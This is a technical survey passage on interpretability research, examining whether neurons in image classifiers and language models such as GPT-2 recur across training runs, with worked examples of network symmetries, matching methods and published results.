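The estimates of 90% and 1% and the tests by Tigges and colleagues all describe finished networks, without a second training run for comparison. Cammarata, however, trained many image classifiers. Nearly all units in the last layer of each improved version were readable, which suggests that the share of readable units can carry over from one training run to another. But the units themselves changed with the size of the network. The label "sports car" might fit a unit in a large network but none in a small one, where a single unit covers cars in general. Networks of the same size might have more similar units, but finding readable units in all of them doesn't show that they do.

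Even the share of single-purpose units may not be fixed. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that they could give small networks more of these units without increasing the loss, just by changing which local minimum training reached. A local minimum is a set of weights that no small adjustment would improve. Two networks can therefore do a task equally well even though one is more readable than the other. The more readable solutions had moderately negative biases. A negative bias, like the −2 of the invented comma unit, keeps a unit inactive unless its input is strong enough. Jermyn and colleagues produced the difference deliberately and in toy models, so ordinary retraining of a large model may produce much less variation.

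If recursive generalization is common, it is another reason to expect units to differ between runs. What a unit ends up responding to would depend on what it responded to at first and which offshoots developed earliest, and both can vary with the starting weights and the order of the data. In one run, a unit for yellow flowers might come to respond to broccoli as well. In another, a unit for green vegetables might respond to broccoli first, and the flower unit would not come to include it. Even if every unit in both runs could be interpreted, "yellow flowers and broccoli" would describe a unit only in the first run.

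## Why should a unit in one run correspond to a unit in another?

Suppose two runs of the same architecture each develop exactly one unit for commas. A researcher who compares unit 412 of the first network with unit 412 of the second will almost certainly miss the match, because nothing in training ties a role to a position in the layer. Pairing the units correctly removes this difference. But two runs can also divide the same computation among their units so differently that no one-to-one pairing would match them.

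### Reordering the units

Apart from a constant added at the end, an MLP layer computes W_out σ(W_in x + b_in). To reorder its units, multiply W_in and b_in by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Each unit keeps its weights but moves to a new position. Since σ treats every unit separately and in the same way, it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it:

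σ(P W_in x + P b_in) = P σ(W_in x + b_in)

The output weights have to move along with their units, so W_out becomes W_out Pᵀ. The matrix Pᵀ reverses what P does, so the two cancel:

W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x + P b_in) = W_out PᵀP σ(W_in x + b_in) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in)

For example, take two units with the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Unit 1 has input weights (1, −1), bias 0 and output weight 3. Unit 2 has input weights (0, 2), bias −1 and output weight 4. On the input (3, 1), their activations are 2 and 1, and the layer's output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the units swap places, along with their weights and biases, the activations are 1 and 2, and the output is still 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. If the output weights had not moved with the units, the output would have been 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11.

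A layer of n units has n! possible orders. For GPT-2 medium, which has 4,096 units per layer, that number has about 13,000 digits. Training is equally likely to produce any of these orders. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that the usual way of choosing starting weights has the same symmetry as the architecture, because the weights of every unit in a layer come from the same distribution. So even if every run developed exactly one comma unit in the same layer, the chance of finding it at position 412 again would be 1 in 4,096.

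### Scale and sign

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys further changes that some activation functions allow. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c does not change what the network computes. In the example, doubling unit 1's input weights raises its activation from 2 to 4, and halving its output weight from 3 to 1.5 keeps its contribution at 6. A label that includes a range of activations, such as "snow above 5", would then need a different range.

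In practice, similar units differ in scale. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting weights. In one network, the most active unit for horizontal lines in the second layer had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the others averaged about 27. All four networks were trained with the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favors some scales over others, so it evidently did not make the scales equal. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that GELU and Swish do not allow exact rescaling, because σ(cz) = cσ(z) holds for every z only if c = 1.

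Sign flips explain how a retrained sentiment unit could have the opposite polarity. They are possible because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). An LSTM cell updates its value by the rule c_new = f · c_old + i · g, where g comes from a tanh, and then outputs o · tanh(c). The network computes f, i and o at each step. Reversing the sign of the weights and bias that produce g reverses g. Since c starts at 0, this also reverses c at every step and therefore the cell's output. If all the weights applied to this output change sign as well, f, i and o stay the same and the network predicts the same text as before, but high values of the sentiment unit now mean an unfavorable review.

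The signs of gated units in Llama and Gemma are similarly arbitrary. A unit's activation is a product that includes the factor w_in · x, so flipping the sign of w_in flips the sign of the activation, and flipping the sign of the output weights cancels the change. If a gated unit in one run is positive for the names of months and negative for legal terms, its counterpart in another run may have the opposite signs. A researcher who looks only for units with a high positive correlation would miss that counterpart.

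### Must two networks that do the same thing have the same units?

Under some conditions, units in different runs must correspond. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) considers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them redundant. If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of units and differ at most in the order and signs of those units. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect units to recur, because the function such a network computes determines its units.

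But the result doesn't extend to ReLU networks. Take two inputs, x and y, and add up the activations of three units:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y)

Now reverse the input weights of all three:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

Both sums always give the same result. For x = 3 and y = 1, the first is 3 + 1 + 0 and the second is 0 + 0 + 4. Yet the two networks have no units in common, and each unit is inactive whenever its reversed version is active. The sums match because the three lists of input weights add up to zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a large network. Still, the example shows that networks can behave identically without having identical units.

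In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that when a network has more units than it needs, a broad class of changes that preserve its function affect its activations only by adding or removing features, duplicating features or merging duplicates, or rescaling features. For example, if the comma unit has an output weight of 4, two copies of it with output weights of 1 and 3 would have the same effect on the output. A network can also contain units with output weights of zero, or groups of units that cancel out. These can respond to anything without affecting the output, so there is no reason to expect them to recur in another run. Each feature that the function depends on survives in at least one unit, though its scale can change and, in ReLU networks, sometimes its sign.

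In practice, two runs rarely compute exactly the same function. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with only two ReLU units on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Different starting weights led to six distinct networks, which fell into two families. Both families solved the task but computed different functions, and the pattern of similarities between responses to different inputs in one family was almost unrelated to the pattern in the other. Even a simple task with no spare units can therefore have more than one solution. Language models trained from different seeds also differ in the probabilities they assign to the next word, so the guarantee for identical functions doesn't apply to them.

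### Why rotating a layer is different

None of these symmetries mixes units arbitrarily. If units could be mixed freely without changing the network's function, each run could end up with a different mixture, and looking for the same unit in two runs would make little sense.

This is the situation in a network without activation functions. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two layers that compute W₂W₁x. If a rotation matrix R mixes the first layer's outputs, the second layer can undo the rotation:

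W₂R⁻¹ · R W₁x = W₂W₁x

An activation function between two layers can prevent the second layer from undoing a rotation of the first layer's totals. Suppose two ReLU units have totals of −1 and −3 for one input, and 1 and −1 for another. Without a rotation, their activations are 0 and 0 for the first input, and 1 and 0 for the second. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees before the ReLU replaces a and b with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. The totals become about 1.41 and −2.83 for the first input, and 1.41 and 0 for the second, so the activations are 1.41 and 0 for both. The next layer then receives the same values for both inputs and cannot recover the different activations they had originally.

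Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out exactly which linear changes can pass through common activation functions in this way in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). For ReLU, these are reorderings combined with positive rescaling. For the logistic function, an older S-shaped activation function, only reorderings are possible. To test the result, they changed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The network recovered much better from random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

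Brown and colleagues rotated one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. Accuracy fell about as much as if the rotated layers had been left untrained with random weights. The network therefore depends on the axes that correspond to single units. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network distinguishes these directions from others and may encourage features to line up with them. But a privileged basis need not be the only one that works. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different seeds and found that they did not converge on the same units, even though all performed well.

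### What happens to labels when researchers rotate a layer

The rotation test in Network Dissection, described earlier, measured how rotation affects labels rather than accuracy. Bau and colleagues designed it to decide between two explanations for readable units. If recognizable concepts lay in most directions, a rotated layer would have about as many concept detectors as the original. If training had lined concepts up with units, rotation would destroy many of the detectors. Far fewer concepts had a detector after the rotation, which suggests that the second explanation is right. The number of detectors fell steadily as the angle grew, as one would expect if the units themselves were the best directions.

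A later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times each for a network trained on scenes and one trained on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. The researchers also retrained the upper layers of the scene network from new starting weights, once with a rotated input and once without. Accuracy improved by a similar amount in both cases, which shows that a network can use a layer equally well whether or not its individual coordinates are readable. Brown and colleagues found that retraining could not make up for a rotation, but they rotated the totals before the activation function. The Network Dissection team rotated a layer's finished output, which the next layer can rotate back.

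Godfrey and colleagues checked whether the activation function is responsible by repeating the test on ResNet-50 and on a version of it without the ReLU at the end of each block. Rotation reduced the number of detectors in the ordinary network but not in the modified one. It increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. The two networks without an activation function there had far fewer detectors to begin with, so the number had less room to fall, but their results support the idea that single units are special only where an activation function acts on them. The results also fit the finding that random directions in BERT's final hidden state looked as meaningful as its coordinates.

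### Coordinates of the hidden state

There is less reason to treat the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream as meaningful units. No activation function acts on the stream, and the rest of the network reads from it and writes to it through matrices. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust these matrices without changing what the network computes. One would then expect features to point in arbitrary directions and contribute a little to every coordinate.

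Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the residual stream's coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis should be about 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary, but it was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same activations at random.

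The researchers then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before other parts of the network read it, depends slightly on the choice of coordinates because it subtracts their average and gives each one its own scale. But the extreme values remained when the researchers replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding errors did not explain them either. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's weights before training and reversing the rotation afterward does not change the result of plain gradient descent, but does change the result of Adam.

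A few extreme coordinates don't show that the coordinates have readable meanings. Extreme coordinates don't seem necessary for good performance either, since transformers trained with random rotations built in performed just as well. When comparing the hidden states of two runs, it therefore makes more sense to look for a rotation that aligns them than to match coordinates one by one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) takes this approach to aligning independently trained models, allowing some parts only to change order and others to mix more freely.

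Attention heads allow even more mixing. A head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by multiplying them together. As Zhao and colleagues show, any invertible mixing of the query's coordinates is harmless if the key's coordinates change to compensate. How much freedom there is thus depends on what a study means by "neuron":

| "Neuron" | Changes that are always possible without altering the network's function |
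|---|---|
| MLP unit with GELU | New order |
| MLP unit or convolution channel with ReLU | New order, any positive scale |
| LSTM cell | New order, reversed sign |
| Gated MLP unit | New order, any scale except zero, reversed sign |
| Hidden-state coordinate | Any rotation, if normalization treats all directions alike |
| Query or key coordinate in a standard attention head | Any invertible mixing within the head |

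### When features have to share units

A privileged basis encourages a network to devote units to single features, but other pressures can outweigh it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) demonstrated this with small networks that had to reconstruct ten features after passing them through five ReLU units. When each feature was present at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature, and the less important features had no unit. Two runs that reached this solution would have the same five units in a different order. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, the best network represented every feature with a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so each unit helped to represent four features.

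The second arrangement leaves much more to chance. Suppose that all ten features are equally important, so it doesn't matter which feature gets which pair of units. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign them. Each assignment can be reordered in only 5!, or 120, ways by swapping the five units, so 30,240 arrangements differ by more than the order of their units. A given unit in one run represents one of 210 possible sets of four features. The chance that any of the five units in another run represents the same set is 5/210, or about 2.4%. A researcher could therefore describe every unit in both runs correctly and find that no description from one run fits a unit in the other.

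In the actual experiment, the features differed in importance, so some arrangements were better than others. Elhage and colleagues also presented only the best of 1,000 trained networks for each setting. Their results show that units can share features in this way, but not how much ordinary runs differ.

Larger toy networks suggest that some labels would carry over to another run. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were moderately rare, the most important ones tended to have units of their own. Many other units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for several minor ones. Such a unit's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature. If another run paired the same main feature with different minor ones, a label based on the inputs that activate the unit most would carry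 over, but a description of its weaker activations would not.

### Sharing a unit by chance

Features can also share a unit when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights make some unit respond slightly more than the others to a given feature, say dogs. Training strengthens this response, and if there is also pressure to keep few units active, that unit becomes the only one that represents dogs. If the same unit also happens to have the strongest initial response to airplanes, it can end up representing both.

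The number of such coincidences is easy to estimate. With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a chance of 1/m of starting out on the same unit. The expected number of pairs that share a unit is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2m

If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is 9,900/2,000, or about 5. The seed determines which pairs these are. If dogs and airplanes share a unit in one run, the chance that they share one in another run is 1 in 1,000.

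In this example, each feature would still have a 90.6% chance of having a unit to itself, so about 82 of the 100 features would have their own unit in both of two runs. If the layer had only 100 units, about 50 pairs of features would be expected to share a unit in each run, and only about 14 features would have their own unit in both runs. The fraction of units that recur could therefore depend heavily on the number of features per unit, even if each run learned exactly the same features.

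These figures assume that every initial coincidence lasts. In the toy networks of Lecomte et al., about half do, those in which one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. The inputs to these networks also never contain two features at once, so sharing a unit causes no confusion. If dogs and airplanes sometimes appeared together, training would favor separating them, and fewer mixtures would probably survive.

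Seeing a unit respond to unrelated things isn't enough to identify the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a collection of unit labels cannot establish superposition, which requires evidence that a layer represents more features than it has units. The causes have different consequences for other runs. If there are too few units, some features must share units in every run, and the seed affects only which ones. If features share by accident, a feature that shares a unit in one run will usually have its own in the next. If arbitrary mixtures are as rare in current language models as Cammarata believes, neither cause can explain many of the differences between their units.

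### Six units in one run and five in another

Two runs can differ even if neither has any arbitrary mixtures. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five. The two sets would span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either set's activations can express the same information about faces. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain poor matches, but they also found cases of unequal numbers, such as four units in one network and three in another that responded to green objects.

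For example, suppose the units respond to the direction a head is turned, with 0 degrees facing the camera. In run A, six units respond most strongly at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. In run B, five units respond most strongly at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Later layers can compute the direction from either set. Five of A's units have a reasonable partner in B, but only the unit at 0 degrees has an exact match. The sixth, which responds to the back of a head, is 36 degrees from the two nearest units in B, and both of those match other units in A better. If every unit must have a different partner, the sixth may be paired with a unit that has nothing to do with heads.

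Matching each unit with its partner in the other run can undo a change of order. A change of scale does not matter if researchers measure similarity by correlation, because doubling a unit's activations does not change its correlations with other units. They can handle reversed signs by also counting strong negative correlations as matches.

A unit that mixes two concepts is harder to match with a unit in another run. Suppose a unit in run A responds equally to yellow flowers and broccoli, while run B has a separate unit for each. If the two concepts are unrelated and vary equally, A's unit will have a correlation of only about 0.71 with either of B's. Adding B's two units together would reproduce A's unit exactly, but this shows only that both networks contain the same information. The label "yellow flowers and broccoli" still fits neither of B's units.

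When the other network lacks a concept entirely, weighted sums of its units don't help either. A procedure that pairs each unit with its most correlated counterpart will still pair the unit that represents the concept, because some unit always has the highest correlation, even if it is low. A complete list of pairs is therefore evidence that units recur only if the correlations are higher than unrelated units would reach by chance.

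## How many units recur when the same architecture is trained from another seed?

Published results range from almost no matching units to reliable agreement between runs, and much of this disagreement comes from differences in method. Every unit has a best match in another run, however poor, so an estimate of how many units recur depends on how researchers pair units and how similar two units must be to count as a match.

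### Pairing units by their activations

Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record every unit's activation on each one. In a convolutional layer, every position in an image counts as a separate input. For unit i of run A and unit j of run B, they compute the correlation

ρ = average of (a_i − m_i)(b_j − m_j) / (s_i s_j)

where a and b are the two activations, m is a unit's average activation and s its standard deviation. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of correlations. An invented one, with three units per run, might look like this:

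| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (commas) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A2 (commas and semicolons) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 (years) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The simplest way to pair the units is to take the highest correlation in each row, called the best match. A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B3, and the average correlation is 0.8. A one-to-one assignment instead gives each unit a different partner, using the pairs with the highest total correlation. A1 keeps B1, but A2 now gets B2, and the average falls to 0.63.

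Best matching is suited to testing whether a label carries over, since it looks for any unit in run B that responds to the same things. But it favors wide layers, as *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows with a small example. Networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while network Z has six units, copies of all those in X and Y. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so Z gets a perfect score with both. The paper's alternative, soft matching, gives each network the same total weight, divided equally among its units, and lets a unit split its weight among several partners. Z then scores only 0.5 with either network. If two layers have the same number of units, the soft-matching score is the average correlation in the best one-to-one assignment.

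Because correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, Li and colleagues also paired units by mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two units' activations, linear or not. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer of their networks were the same under both measures, so correlation seems adequate for pairing units.

### Subtracting a rotated baseline

A correlation of 0.4 between units in two language models doesn't by itself show that a particular unit has a counterpart. Units in two models usually share some behavior, if only because many of them behave differently on code and on prose, and an arbitrary mixture of units would share some of that behavior too.

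Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a match depends on the individual units. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other run by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures. Excess correlation is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other runs:

excess = average of (best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a mixture)

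Suppose a comma unit in run A has these invented values in four other runs:

| Other run | Best unit | Best mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one narrowly fails. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applies the same threshold to each pair of models separately, which would make the unit universal with respect to B, C and D but not E. A unit's best correlations usually differ less than this between runs. In GPT-2 medium, the highest and lowest of a unit's four best correlations were 0.049 apart on average, and 0.105 apart for universal units. A unit with a close counterpart in one run therefore tends to have one in the others.

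### Image classifiers with equal accuracy and different units

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting weights, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then compared convolution channels in the same layer of each network. In the first layer, each channel's best correlation with a channel in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some channels had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close match. Matches were closest on average in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

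For most channels, the best match was also the partner in the one-to-one assignment. Where the two differed, the assigned partner was often a much worse match, as expected if one network used six units for something that another did with five. However, no baseline was subtracted from the correlations, so it is unclear how far the weaker matches exceed the correlations a rotated layer would give.

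Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, matched sets of units that could differ in size, so six face units in one run could match five in another. Two sets match if weighted sums of the activations in each set can reproduce every unit in the other, with an error of at most ε times the size of that unit's activations. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any that the remaining units of the other layer cannot reproduce, until there are no more to remove.

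Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, using VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers, the largest match contained a small share of the units, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. Layers near the input or output sometimes matched better, which they attribute to the networks receiving the same images and having to give the same answers. Even there, most matches involved large sets that did not break down into smaller ones, so hardly any single unit or small group had a counterpart.

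This standard is strict. Two single units match only if the cosine similarity of their activations (like a correlation, but without subtracting the averages) is at least √(1 − ε²), which is 0.95 for ε = 0.3 and 0.87 for ε = 0.5. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 would fail at both values of ε, even though a label might well carry over from one unit to the other.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objected that two networks could have identical outputs and still no match in a hidden layer. The paper's example contains an arithmetic error, and its two small networks actually give different outputs for one of the two inputs. The objection is still correct, because the pair of three-unit ReLU networks with reversed input weights, described earlier, always gives the same output, yet no unit in either is a weighted sum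 of units in the other. A low score is therefore not enough to conclude that two networks have learned different things. Someone who wants to reuse a label still can't, since the other network has no unit that the label would fit.

Brown and colleagues tested whether wider networks, which might have room for every useful unit, develop the same units in each run. They trained versions of the classifier ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the usual width, then found the best one-to-one assignment between the channels of two runs. The average correlation between matched channels hardly changed with width. Except at the narrowest width, two trained networks matched less closely than two untrained ones, so a moderate raw correlation is poor evidence that training led two networks to the same unit. Untrained channels may be easy to match because they mostly respond to coarse properties such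 as brightness.

Brown and colleagues also reinterpreted a result that seemed to support convergence. If researchers reorder the units of one network to match another and then average the two sets of weights, the averaged network works better the wider the originals are. But averaging also worked better with wider networks when no units were reordered, and even when one of the two networks was random. Wide networks therefore seem to tolerate changes to their weights better, which doesn't require their units to be more alike across networks.

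They found that units matched much more closely across two runs when the second run kept the first two trained blocks of the first and trained only the rest from new random weights. This worked in both ConvNeXt models and vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. Ordinary runs may therefore diverge partly because their early layers differ and the later layers build on them.

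### Five runs of GPT-2

The most detailed count for language models comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who ran five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds on 100 million tokens of varied text. They compared each of the 98,304 MLP units in one model with every MLP unit in every layer of the other four, nearly 10 billion pairs per model. Only 1,253 units, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5.

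The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The latter is about 1,530 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP units, which is more than in the larger model. Gurnee and colleagues had not expected this and did not settle on an explanation.

To sort the universal units into families, they wrote several hundred automatic tests for properties such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". Each test measures how much of the variation in a unit's activation the property accounts for:

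share explained = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance without the property + β × variance with it] / total variance

where β is the fraction of tokens that have the property. Suppose 5% of tokens follow a comma, and a unit's activation averages 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.01 within each group. The total variance is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0575, so "follows a comma" explains 1 − 0.01/0.0575, or about 83%, of the variation.

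The main families were:

- *Single words or word pieces.* These units were the most common and mostly sat in the first two layers. Some responded to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 English letters had such a unit.
- *The previous token.* The real comma unit belongs here. This family was most common in layers 4 to 6.
- *Position.* These units depend on how far a token is from the start of the text, whatever the token is.
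- *Grammar.* Some units responded to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and they occurred at all depths.
- *Topic or context.* Examples include units for places in Canada or Japan, medical text, and languages other than English.

Many universal units in the later layers also had a recognizable effect on the output. Some raised the probability of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and some lowered it. Others divided the vocabulary into two groups, making one more likely and the other less likely. One unit in the last layer barely changed which token ranked highest but made the model's predictions less certain.

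Universal units also had strongly negative biases. The total that enters their activation function, w · x + b, was usually below zero but occasionally far above it, which makes its distribution skewed. For most other units, the totals roughly followed a bell curve, with a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. A unit that responds to one specific and fairly rare thing should have a skewed distribution, so recurrence and readability seem to go together in GPT-2. But Gurnee and colleagues sorted only universal units into families, so their work doesn't show how many of the others are readable.

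The number of distinct roles that recur is probably even lower than 1,253, because many universal units seemed to duplicate one another, which surprised the researchers. For example, 105 of them responded to the marker for the beginning of a text. Best matching could count all 105 as universal even if another run had only one such unit. Few of the apparent duplicates had identical weights. Near-duplicates might respond to the same frequent trigger but to different rare ones, or they might make partly independent errors that cancel when later layers combine their outputs.

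### Why agreement can be above chance but rare

Brown and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge on the same units, while Khosla and Williams concluded that they do in part. Both teams compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Brown and colleagues examined how close to perfect the match was and whether training improved it. Khosla and Williams rotated the axes of one network step by step and measured how well its units matched those of a run from another seed. Agreement was highest with no rotation and fell steadily as the angle grew, in both early and late convolutional layers. The units of two runs can therefore be more alike than random mixtures of units would be, but still far from identical.

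de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a similar but smaller effect in language models. Their "units" are coordinates of the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. They recorded these for 627 sentences and compared Pythia-160M with 12 other models, only one of which was the same architecture trained from another seed. For each coordinate, they chose the best match on one part of the sentences and measured its correlation on another part. The separate test matters with so few inputs. If a coordinate had no real counterpart, the best of 768 candidates could still reach a correlation of about 0.17 by chance on the 376 or so sentences used for matching, but should average close to 0 on new ones.

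Across the 12 pairs, the average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The native axes gave the higher correlation in every pair. The retrained Pythia-160M matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its correlation by about as much as it did for the other models. In a separate test, de Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models from different seeds through training, at five sizes. The gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Training evidently produces a little agreement between the axes.

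They also searched for the rotation that best aligned each pair of models. For all 12 pairs, this learned rotation matched new sentences much better than the native axes did. If one model's coordinates were just the other's in a different order, the native axes would have given the best result. Much of what the models share therefore lies in combinations of coordinates.

A count of "1 to 5%" can be compatible with agreement above chance. Suppose 4% of a layer's units have an excess correlation of 0.5 and the rest have none. The average excess is then 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. A researcher who averages over the layer could find a small but very reliable advantage for the real units, while one who counts close matches would find almost none. A tiny advantage shared by all units would give the same average with no close matches, so we can infer little from an average above chance about whether a given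 label carries over.

The studies also differ in what they count as a unit:

| Study | What counts as a unit | Comparison between seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Convolution channel | Raw correlation | First-layer best matches from about 0.3 to nearly 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly convolution channels | Sets that reproduce each other | Almost no match in deep networks |
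| Brown and colleagues | Convolution channel, in the width test | One-to-one assignment | No closer match in wider networks |
| Khosla and Williams | Unit of a convolutional layer | Native against rotated axes | Better match with native axes |
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP unit | Best match minus rotated baseline | 1.3% to 4.2% above 0.5 |
| de Varda and colleagues | Residual-stream coordinate | Native against rotated axes | Small gap, 0.014 on average after training |

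The last two rows are easy to confuse because both concern language models. An activation function acts on each MLP unit separately but not on the coordinates of the residual stream, so we would expect those coordinates to agree less across seeds. Averaging over a sentence also removes much of the detail that labels describe. For example, a coordinate that responded to commas would show only how common commas were in the sentence.

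### What moves the percentage

Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold for calling a unit universal. A lower threshold would raise the share of universal units, and even the threshold of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a label carries over. A unit that responds equally to yellow flowers and broccoli has a correlation of 0.71 with a unit that responds to yellow flowers alone. If the baseline were 0.2, the excess correlation would be 0.51, enough for the first unit to count as universal, although half its label would be wrong in the other run.

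A label that describes only a unit's strongest activations can also carry over when the correlation is low. Suppose a *Titanic* unit in each of two runs has an activation of 15 on the same 300 tokens out of a million, and an activation of 1 on 100,000 other tokens, chosen independently in each run. The top 300 examples are identical, but the many weak activations reduce the correlation to about 0.43. This is unlikely to explain most of the failures in GPT-2, because a unit with such rare, strong activations would have a kurtosis far above 3, and most non-universal units have a kurtosis close to 3.

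The baseline can also cause real matches to be missed. No correlation exceeds 1, so a unit with a baseline above 0.5 cannot reach an excess of 0.5, even if every other run contains an exact copy of it. This could happen to units that follow a broad property shared by much of the layer. Sparse units that respond to something specific are less likely to resemble a random mixture, which may be one reason they dominate the list of universal units.

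A baseline can also vary with model size. Using a different measure of similarity, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that when the score is the highest of many layer comparisons, correcting it for chance can turn an upward trend with model size into a downward one. If the rotated baseline also rises with size, that could partly explain why GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal units than GPT-2 small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many MLP units as GPT-2 small, but its correlations and baselines are distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium.

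Finally, how many units appear to recur depends on the text used to compare them. Suppose two units both average 1 on code and 0 on prose, and their activations vary independently around those averages with a variance of 0.05. On a collection that is half code and half prose, the difference between the two adds a shared variance of 0.25, so the units' correlation is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. On code alone, it is 0. The label "code" would carry over from one unit to the other, but a more specific label for what each unit responds to within code would not. Adding more text in the same proportions would make the estimate of 0.83 more precise, but would not reveal that the units are uncorrelated within code.

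### Similar numbers of detectors

Network Dissection (Bau et al.) retrained AlexNet from new starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors and distinct concepts. Similar totals don't show that the same concepts recur, and even identical lists of concepts wouldn't show that the same units do.

Two units with the same label can respond to different things because the threshold for counting as a detector is low. A channel can count as a dog detector when only 8 of the 100 pixels in its mask fall on dogs. Two such channels, one in each run, might not share any pixels, because their masks could cover different parts of the dogs and different parts of the background. Two nearly identical channels can also receive different labels if "dog" scores slightly higher than "cat" in one run and slightly lower in the other. To find out whether a unit recurs, researchers have to compare its activations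 with those of a specific unit in the other run.

Other aggregate statistics are also stable across seeds. Li and colleagues found that average activation varied widely from unit to unit but had almost the same distribution in all four networks. In all five GPT-2 medium models, units that promote a group of related tokens became more common after the middle layers, and units that suppress such a group became much more common near the end. Someone training a sixth model could therefore expect many suppressing units in its last layers, but would probably have to work out again which tokens most of them suppress.

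## Which units recur across different models, and does their share grow with size?

Two runs from different seeds share an architecture and usually training data. If a unit also recurs in a network with a different architecture, trained on different data for a different purpose, the most likely cause is something in the images or text themselves. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for such units in eight vision models, including a classifier, a version of CLIP and three image generators.

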